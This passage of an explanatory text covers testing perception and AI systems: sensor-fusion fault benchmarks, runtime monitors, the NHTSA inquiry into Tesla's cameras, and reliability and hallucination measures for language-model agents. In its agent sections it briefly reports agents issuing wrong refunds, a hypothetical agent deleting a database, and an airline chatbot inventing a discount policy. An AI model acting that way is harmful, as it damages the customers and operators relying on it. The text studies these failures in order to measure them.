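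No method that estimates accuracy from a model's inputs and outputs alone can work for every change. Two hospitals could have identical scans, but one might count a collapse only if it is wider than 2 cm, while the other counts anything wider than 1 cm. The model's outputs would be the same at both, and so would any accuracy estimate based on the inputs and outputs. If the model is right on 95% of scans at one hospital and 85% at the other, the estimate is off by at least 5 percentage points at one of them. Ruling this out requires assuming that there has been no concept shift.

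Label-free estimates are still useful for deciding which of twenty new sites to check first. The check itself needs labels, though often not many. With 200 randomly chosen cases and a true accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 5 points. The miss rate is harder to establish because it can only be measured on scans that show the condition, and at a clinic where 5 scans in 1,000 show a collapsed lung, a random sample of 200 contains about one.

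## Testing several sensors together

A second sensor offers another way to check a system without labels, because a camera and a laser scanner pointed at the same street should detect the same pedestrian. The second sensor can also take over when the first fails. Both benefits depend on the sensors failing at different times, and testing each sensor alone does not reveal whether they do.

### What each sensor measures

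A camera records the brightness and colour of light in a grid of pixels. It captures lane markings and traffic lights well, but software has to infer distance from cues such as apparent size.

Lidar emits laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. The echoes produce a cloud of accurately placed points that has no colour and becomes sparser with distance.

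Radar measures distance with radio waves. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 10 metres per second raises it by about 5,100 hertz. Radar's angular resolution is coarse, so it can fail to distinguish a stopped car from the bridge above it. But fog, which scatters visible light and lidar pulses, has almost no effect on radar, because radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are only a hundredth of a millimetre across.

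Sensor fusion combines these readings into one estimate. A simple method for two distance readings is to weight each by 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose a camera puts a car at 52 metres with a σ of 4 metres, and lidar puts it at 50 metres with a σ of 0.2 metres (invented figures). The weighted average is 50.0 metres, almost exactly the lidar reading. If a fault then makes the lidar output 70 metres, the average becomes 69.96 metres. The calculated standard deviation of this average is still 0.2 metres, because it depends only on the two σ values, not on how much the readings disagree.

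Many current detectors combine the data earlier. BEVFusion, a well-known design, converts camera images and lidar points into features on a shared top-down grid of the ground. It joins the two sets of features cell by cell and passes them to one network, which outputs the boxes. How much that network relies on each sensor depends on its training. If a developer trains it only on intact data, the training includes no examples with a missing sensor.

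### Faults to inject

A fault test starts with recordings from working sensors and damages them in a controlled way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, did this to nuScenes, a set of drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. Their settings give an idea of suitable strengths:

| Fault | Example | Three strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor lost | Camera views missing | 2, 4 or 5 of 6 |
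| Sensor present but degraded | Fog on both sensors | Visibility of 300, 150 or 50 m |
| | Lidar beams missing | 8, 16 or 20 of 32 |
| Misaligned in space | One sensor rotated against the other | 1°, 2° or 3°, on 20%, 40% or 60% of the data |
| Misaligned in time | A frame that stays frozen | With a chance of 20%, 40% or 60% |
| Two faults at once | Camera views and lidar beams missing | As above, together |

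Misalignment is easy to underrate because each sensor still works correctly on its own. If one sensor is rotated by 3° relative to another, an object 50 metres away appears shifted sideways by 2.6 metres, so a pedestrian's lidar points may land on a parked van in the camera image. A delay of a tenth of a second between the sensors has a similar effect at 100 km/h, since the car travels 2.8 metres in that time.

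For every fault, the tester should keep the operating threshold fixed and measure the miss rate again. The tester should also introduce faults in the middle of a drive, because a car that can drive with a camera missing from the start may still react badly when one fails on the road. The system passes if it stays within its permitted miss rate, or if it detects the fault and hands over control or stops in time.

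### Six detectors and sixteen kinds of damage

Liu and colleagues tested six camera-lidar detectors on 16 kinds of damage. Two affected only the cameras, three only the lidar and five both sensors, and the remaining six paired a camera fault with a lidar fault. They scored each detector with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. The "resilience score" is the share of the undamaged score that a detector keeps, averaged over the three strengths and all 16 kinds. Multiplying the two gives the average score under damage:

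| Detector | Undamaged NDS | Share kept | Average NDS under damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1% | 44.0 |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% | 49.0 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% | 39.2 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1% | 42.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0% | 40.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness does not strongly correlate with performance on undamaged data. The correlation between the first two columns is 0.46 across these six detectors. With so few detectors, it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be distinguishable from no correlation, so the benchmark can't establish how strong the relation is. But choosing the detector with the highest undamaged score, Is-Fusion, would have been a mistake here, because CMT did better on damaged data.

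The benchmark's "Cross Sensor" faults, which drop lidar beams to imitate a cheaper lidar model, were among the most harmful, alone or combined with missing camera data. Losing camera views or frames did little harm by itself, and neither did losing 75% to 95% of the readings in some lidar echoes, but the two together were serious. These detectors apparently rely mainly on lidar and use the cameras as a supplement. A programme that tests one fault at a time would therefore have passed several of the detectors on faults that are dangerous in pairs.

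Fog and timing misalignment had little effect at the two lower strengths but a severe effect at the highest. A fog test that stopped at a visibility of 150 metres would have missed the severe effect at 50 metres.

On a second task, drawing a map of lanes and road edges, snow cut the average precision of all four models tested from between 62 and 74 on undamaged data to between 19 and 24. HIMap, the model with the best undamaged score, kept the smallest share of its score under damage, 50.3%. It still had the highest average score under damage, 37.4, because its undamaged score was so much higher than the others. A requirement should therefore limit the error rate under each fault and leave measures of the share kept to researchers.

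All the damage in *MSC-Bench* is artificial. The benchmark also leaves out the nuScenes car's five radars, so it can't show whether radar would have helped in fog.

### A missing sensor and a misleading one

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, modified BEVFusion to cope with the loss of a sensor. They trained the network that follows the fusion step on a shuffled mixture of lidar data, camera data and both. When both sensors are present, the preferred version averages their features. When one is missing, the features of the other pass through unchanged. The table gives NDS on a scale from 0 to 1, with UniBEV, an earlier design for the same purpose, as a comparison:

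| | Both sensors | No camera | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.107 |
| UniBEV | 0.685 | 0.653 | 0.424 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.244 |

The repair works very well when all cameras fail. But it also shows that the cameras add little to this detector's score when everything works, and the detector is nearly useless without lidar. A buyer therefore can't assume that either sensor could replace the other. UniBEV is slightly less accurate in normal use but performs much better, though still poorly, when the lidar fails.

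SB-BEVFusion's advantage was small when the data was damaged. It kept 76.8% of its undamaged score on average, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion and 76.6% for UniBEV. In the heaviest fog, it scored 0.357, about half its score with no camera at all. If that fog left the lidar data clean, as the test's name ("camera fog") suggests, switching the cameras off would have almost doubled the score. The detector had no signal to switch them off, because a foggy image still arrives on time and in the right format.

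In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) handle damaged sensor data by freezing a trained detector and inserting small networks just before the points where it reads camera and lidar features. Each network computes a correction and adds it to the features. The corrections start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training on damaged data then adjusts only the inserted networks. The system needs no information about the kind of damage.

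They tested the method on finding cars in KITTI-C, a set of street scenes with 20 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. Average precision for one of their detectors changed as follows:

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Average of all 20 kinds | 73.7 | 77.0 |

The average loss from damage fell from 14.3% to 10.5% of the undamaged score. In snow, correcting the camera features alone produced almost all of the improvement, so bad camera features had been lowering the detector's score even though it also used lidar.

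The repaired detector still performs far worse in snow than in clear weather. RoboFusion, which changes the detector itself, has a reported score of 85.3 in the same category, though Thai and colleagues treat such published scores only as context because the set-ups differ. Their own full results come from one training run per model. On a second benchmark with sensor failures, the method gave a much smaller gain, raising the share of precision retained by another detector from 80.1% to 81.4%. The method is also not designed to replace a sensor that has failed completely, so a car would need something like Essl and colleagues' training as well.

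### When both sensors miss together

If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog. That cause alone produces joint misses at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Coincidences among the other misses add about 0.8 per 10,000. With 10,000 pedestrians, the expected counts are:

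| | Lidar detects | Lidar misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 9,811 | 89 |
| Camera misses | 89 | 11 |

There are 11 joint misses instead of 1, although each sensor's own miss rate is still exactly 1%.

Reliability engineers call the failure of several sensors from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Adding a third sensor helps only if the shared cause doesn't affect it. Three independent sensors that each miss 1% of pedestrians would all miss the same pedestrian about once in a million cases, but if the same fog disables all three, the joint miss rate stays near 1 in 1,000. If the third sensor is instead a radar that fog doesn't affect, and that misses 1% for unrelated reasons, the joint rate falls to roughly 1 in 90,000.

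Two sensors' failures can be correlated even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose each sensor misses 10.5% of encounters in fog and 0.5% in clear air, and 5% of encounters happen in fog. Each sensor then misses 1% of encounters overall. Their misses are independent within each kind of weather, yet both sensors miss the same encounter 1 time in 1,740, nearly six times the rate of 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying their overall miss rates. In fog, this joint miss rate is 1 in 91. A requirement for a fused system should therefore limit the joint miss rate separately for each operating condition.

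Weather is the most obvious reason for a car's sensors to fail together, but there are many others. A bent bracket can shift both sensors, and a faulty clock can delay both data streams. If the same people labelled the training data for both detectors and never marked wheelchair users, both detectors may miss them. In a design like BEVFusion, all data pass through a single network, so adding sensors cannot compensate if that network fails.

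To support a claim that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 independent encounters with no joint misses. Showing that the sensors' misses are not independent is much easier. If they were independent and 1 joint miss was expected in 10,000 encounters, the chance of seeing 11 or more would be about 1 in 100 million.

### Checks while the car is driving

A running system has no labels, but it can check whether its outputs are consistent. One check compares sensors. For the earlier distance readings, divide the difference by the standard deviation that the difference should have:

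z = |difference| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Readings of 52 and 50 metres give a z of 2/4.0, or 0.5, which is unremarkable. When the faulty lidar reads 70, z is 4.5. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever z exceeds 3 would catch that fault if the errors have the stated sizes.

How often it catches a fault depends on how large the fault is. If the camera and lidar errors follow bell curves, the chance of an alarm on any one reading is:

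| Lidar error | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 4 m | 2% |
| 8 m | 16% |
| 18 m | 93% |

A healthy pair of sensors also exceeds the limit in 0.27% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, that makes about 97 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 1,400 hours if successive errors were independent. They seldom are, because a cause such as glare lasts for many frames, so the actual reduction has to be measured on recordings. Waiting for three readings also delays the response, and a vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time.

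Checks over time need only one sensor. A pedestrian detected 20 metres ahead in one frame should not vanish in the next unless something has come between her and the car. She also should not move faster than a person can run. If her bounding box moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, her speed would be 20 metres per second, much faster than any sprinter, so the system has probably misplaced her or matched the boxes of two different people.

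Sensors can agree and still be wrong. In the table of 10,000 pedestrians, comparing the camera and lidar outputs reveals 178 disagreements, but not the 11 cases where both sensors miss the pedestrian. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, those 11 are the only misses left, and the comparison catches none of them. It is still useful for finding a sensor that has begun to fail before the other one fails too.

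### Finding the faulty sensor

When two sensors disagree, the comparison gives no indication of which one is wrong. More checks can help, if the system keeps track of which components each check involves. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) set out a formal way to do this in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, using what they call a diagnostic graph. It works in these steps:

1. Draw a node for every fault that could occur, such as a misplaced object in the lidar detector's output.
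2. Draw a node for every check, and connect it to the faults that could make it fail.
3. While the car drives, record which checks pass and which fail.
4. Find the smallest set of faults that would explain all these results.

A car with a camera, a lidar and a radar can check whether each pair of sensors agrees. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, a single fault in the camera would explain the results. If the camera is working, both of the others must be faulty. With only a camera and a lidar, a single fault in either one could explain a disagreement. In general, identifying k faulty sensors by comparing them with each other takes at least 2k + 1 sensors, because with fewer, there could be at least as many faulty sensors as working ones, and the faulty ones could agree with each other.

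The explanation with the fewest faults can be wrong when faults share a cause. Suppose the lidar and radar are mounted on one bracket and the bracket bends. Both shift in the same direction and still agree with each other, so the method wrongly identifies the camera as faulty. Once the designer adds the bracket to the graph as something that can fail, a bent bracket and a faulty camera each count as a single fault, so the number of faults no longer distinguishes the two explanations.

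Antonante and colleagues also give a version that weighs faults by their probability. If the camera is at fault 1% of the time and the bracket 0.1% of the time (invented rates), and both faults would produce the same pattern of results, the probability that the camera is at fault is 1/1.1, or 91%. A third version learns the relations between faults and checks from examples. The team tested the monitors in a driving simulator on Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, where they outperformed simpler methods and added little computation. However, the simulations included only faults that someone had thought of, and a graph can only be used to identify faults in components that its designer included.

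### Noticing that the view has gone bad

A car that relies only on cameras can't check them against another type of sensor. Their views may overlap, but fog affects all of them. The car has to judge from the images alone whether they are still good enough, which is hard because its detector may find nothing both when the road is empty and when fog hides another car.

Some signs of a degraded camera image are simple to compute. Glare drives many pixels to their maximum value, dirt on the lens leaves a patch that never changes while the car moves, and fog reduces contrast. In daylight fog, the contrast of an object at distance d falls to roughly e^(−3d/V) of its clear-air value, where V is the visibility in metres. An object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast when visibility is 150 metres, but only 5% when visibility is 50 metres, which is about the least a person can make out.

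A useful limit on visibility depends on speed. The car in the earlier example needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 69 metres from 100 km/h. When visibility is 50 metres, an object 21 metres away keeps 28% of its contrast, but one 69 metres away keeps less than 2%. An image that is acceptable at 50 km/h may therefore be far from acceptable at 100 km/h.

If the system relies on a human driver to take over, the warning has to come even earlier. If the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, a car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres in that time and another 55 while braking, for a total of 138 metres. A warning given when the system first detects a stopped car in the fog comes much too late, so the system has to warn the driver when it detects the fog.

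Testing a degradation monitor requires three measurements at each severity of fog, glare or dirt: the share of bad views it flags, the false alarms per hour in good views, and the distance or time left when the alert begins. The third is needed because a monitor could have a perfect detection rate even if it always raised the alert only one second before impact.

### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

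The American investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns monitoring software that allegedly fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Until 2021, Tesla's cars used cameras and radar. According to NHTSA, when the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed software to detect degraded views and installed it through an update.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count was nine crashes, and the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) of about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA also listed six more recent incidents to examine. It believes the crash count may be too low for part of the period, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

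The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation software the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Finer brightness readings could plausibly help with glare, which often saturates pixels. They would help less in dense fog, which scatters most of the light from a distant object before it reaches the lens.

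In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for much of what a test report on a degradation monitor should contain, including counts of right and wrong detections, the thresholds and any changes to them, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It also asked about updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether these had increased missed detections. Another question was about Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. The alert's design matters because a monitor that detects fog correctly can still fail if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

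NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would help calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, but they don't separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in sunshine. In the same letter, NHTSA quoted public statements, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked whether they are accurate.

Another NHTSA request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The contents are not public, and the title alone proves little. NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

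Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and driver alerts (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was then still open, and there had been no recall. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese commentary dated 5 December and labelled as AI-written, still treats the inquiry as ongoing.

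### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Musk's explanation for dropping the other sensors, as summarised in the same commentary, is that conflicting sensors create an ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla developed a high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, then gave it up on the grounds that it lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio.

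The problem is real, as the invented counts for camera and lidar illustrate. If the car brakes only when both sensors report a pedestrian, it misses 189 of 10,000, almost twice as many as with one sensor. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it misses only 11 but also brakes for every false report from either sensor. Needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash. The low scores in fog and snow also give the concern some support, because a detector can do worse with a bad sensor than without it. A car with only cameras also has fewer parts to align and synchronise.

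But this is a stronger argument against poor fusion than against a second sensor. A system that always ignored its radar would detect exactly as much as one without radar, so adding radar makes detection worse only if the system uses it badly. Without radar, there would still be uncertainty about whether a car is hidden in the fog, but the system would have no reading to compare with the camera's. A strong radar echo when the camera image is blank is good evidence that the camera's view has degraded.

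When sensors disagree, the right response depends on the conditions. Suppose that when only the radar reports an obstacle, the obstacle is real 1 time in 1,000 in clear air and 1 time in 3 in dense fog (invented figures). If missing an obstacle is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1%. It should therefore ignore a radar-only report in clear air and brake for one in dense fog. A designer would have to measure from recorded drives how often such reports are real in each condition, and the car would have to detect the fog.

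Cost is a weaker argument for cameras than it used to be. 试驾备忘录 reports that a car lidar costs around a thousand yuan in China and that cars priced at about 100,000 yuan now have one. Lidar would still be a doubtful backup for the crashes NHTSA is investigating, because fog and dust scatter its pulses too. Radar is the better candidate for those conditions, but the camera-lidar benchmarks contain no evidence about it.

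There is a strong case for adding a sensor that fails for different reasons than cameras do to a car that drives in fog without human supervision, provided the maker measures how often the sensors miss the same thing and tests what happens when they conflict. A supervised car could in principle manage with cameras and a dependable, early warning to the driver, but NHTSA alleges that Tesla's warning is defective. Tesla is well placed to supply better evidence because it has run its system with and without radar. NHTSA has asked it for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons of performance across versions.

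## Testing language models and agents

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, whereas a detector that processes the same recording twice will normally output the same boxes. An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, may approve a refund on one attempt and deny it on the next. A test that runs each task once can't detect this variation. A confidence score is also harder to obtain, because a written answer or a series of actions doesn't come with one number for the whole.

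### Why runs differ

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

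A language model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output builds on that choice. For an agent that issues refunds, one changed word can lead to a different search and then a different refund.

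Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Four successes in five runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and measure how repeatable the outcome is. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Their consistency score is

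1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

Four successes in five runs give a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Three successes give 0.04, and five give 1. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures repeatability separately from accuracy.

Two agents can both have 80% accuracy but differ greatly in consistency. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task will succeed five times in a row on about 33% of them (0.8⁵). An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest will succeed five times in a row on 80% of them, and its operator can find the failing tasks and give them to a person.

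Developers can hide the difference by reporting pass@5, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five runs. The first agent would score 99.97%. The stricter measure, pass^5, counts only tasks solved in all five runs. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses pass^5 for its benchmark of 80 data-analysis tasks.

Even five successes in five runs support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the agent succeeds on that task more than 55% of the time. With so few runs, the consistency score is also too high on average. It averages about 0.49 instead of 0.36 for a task with a true success rate of 80%, and 0.2 instead of 0 for a task with a true success rate of 50%. An earlier preprint of the paper contained a mistake in the consistency calculation, so older figures may not be comparable.

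### Three sources of confidence

**Token probabilities** measure how likely the model was to write particular words. They work best when the answer is a single letter or word, as in the multiple-choice tests that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used to look for hidden miscalibration. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give only 0.36. The probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. A model that is certain of a date might write "March 2019" with a probability of 0.5, "in March of 2019" with 0.3 and "03/2019" with 0.2 (invented figures). If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning often almost determines the final answer. A probability near 1 then shows that the answer fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

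**Repeated answers** measure how stable the content is. The tester asks the same question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing even if their wording differs, and calculates the share in the largest group. This takes ten times as many model calls and requires a person or another model to decide which answers agree. It also misses errors that the model makes every time, such as a misconception common in its training data. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so agreement between copies is weak evidence that they are right. Repeating an agent's task also requires a copy of its environment, so that actions such as issuing a refund are not carried out ten times for real.

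**The model's own statement** is the easiest confidence estimate to collect. After a task, the tester asks the agent how likely it is to have succeeded. This estimate can reflect everything in the agent's record, including a failed search or a missing file. But it is generated text, so it is not guaranteed to match how often the agent succeeds. Models may also use only a few round values, which made temperature scaling backfire in the case described earlier.

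A tester can check the calibration and AUROC of any of these numbers, but good results for one don't carry over to another. Timing also matters, because a low confidence stated after the agent has sent money can trigger a review but can't prevent the payment.

### Twelve measures for agents

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four groups of measures, which they drew from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. On every measure, 1 is the best score:

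| Group | Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Successes and failures across runs |
| | Mix of actions | How often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data fields or formats change |
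| | Wording | The same ratio when instructions are rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations |

The overall score is the average of the first three groups, with only the Brier measure used for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare but catastrophic harm.

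The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used a set of 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

The agents attempted every task five times. The team had GPT-4o rephrase each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data. The only measure of confidence was the agents' own ratings after each task. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules, so the safety results include the judge's errors.

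### What 24 months of new models changed

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, so agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. Their token and compute use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

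Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, though the effect varied greatly between models and the newest ones did modestly better. An agent should do the same thing whether a customer asks to "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". Artificial Analysis now includes a related test, AA-Symmetry, in an index for models that make decisions. It checks whether a decision stays the same after the tester moves or rewords the options, or negates the question.

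The wording measure can miss changes in which tasks an agent solves because it compares only average accuracy. If an agent solves 20 of 26 tasks with the original wording and 20 with the new wording, it scores 1, even if the six tasks it fails are entirely different. A tester should also count the tasks whose result changed.

Calibration improved noticeably, most in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. An operator could therefore estimate well how many GAIA tasks had failed without knowing which ones to check, as with the blunt score in the X-ray example.

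Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, though 26 tasks are far too few to show that they are rare enough for an airline.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. The formula may also be part of the reason. A model that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency, but if its successor solves the task in half of its runs, the score falls towards 0. Some of the lack of progress on consistency may therefore come from tasks that models used to fail every time and now sometimes solve.

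The small number of tasks also limits comparisons. With 26 tasks and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is up to 8 percentage points, and running each task five times doesn't make up for having so few tasks. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran at their makers' default settings. Even the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that now lead the rankings.

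### When the answer key is wrong

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues in 2025 found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions, which is why only 26 remained.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set than on the full set, and that safety and predictability improved for almost all agents. Calibration improved the most. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 50 tasks and solves 45. If faulty answer keys cause 10 of its correct solutions to be marked wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 70% and it appears overconfident by 20 percentage points. Recalibrating the agent on those results would make its confidence less accurate.

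Consistency did not reliably improve on the corrected tasks. A faulty answer key can even raise it, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is marked wrong each time and still gets a consistency score of 1. Testers therefore need to check the key wherever a confident agent fails every run, and also check a sample of its successes.

### Whether capability will be enough

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, since one may fail on a fixed set of tasks while the other fails unpredictably. One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for agents with perfect accuracy, which are perfectly consistent and can truthfully state a confidence of 1 every time, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

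The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. For an agent with an average accuracy of a, the true consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The overall score also rises with accuracy through its Brier component. An agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 on that component at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though it would be no better at telling which tasks it had failed. This makes the small overall gains more surprising.

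High accuracy on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that a system will handle rephrased requests or new tools. It is also a poor measure of how severe the system's failures are. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks and deletes a database in the other 1% is very consistent, but few companies would let it work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but that failure rate may be unacceptable without review.

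More consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and Rabanser and colleagues let users drop measures that conflict with their purpose.

### Wrong answers and declined questions

A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had referred him to a person instead of answering, the airline would have lost a few minutes of staff time.

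*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gives models credit for declining to answer. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

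The hallucination rate in this test is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time and otherwise declined or answered in part. It doesn't mean that half of all answers were wrong.

The net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 still scores 67 on it.

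In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. The published figures are enough to work out how many wrong answers four of the models give ("about" marks values derived from the others):

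| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 |

Fable has the highest hallucination rate of the four models but gives fewer wrong answers than Opus. Compared with Carbon, Fable gives about 21 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 7 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice of the two unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong answer did 99 times as much harm, all four models would do worse than one that declined every question.

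The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines 25. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 25 wrong answers, but its rate rises from 50% to 83%.

The term "hallucination rate" is used for more than one measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. The two companies are evidently measuring different things, so a requirement that limits the hallucination rate must specify the formula and the test questions.

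### Does scoring by accuracy reward guessing?

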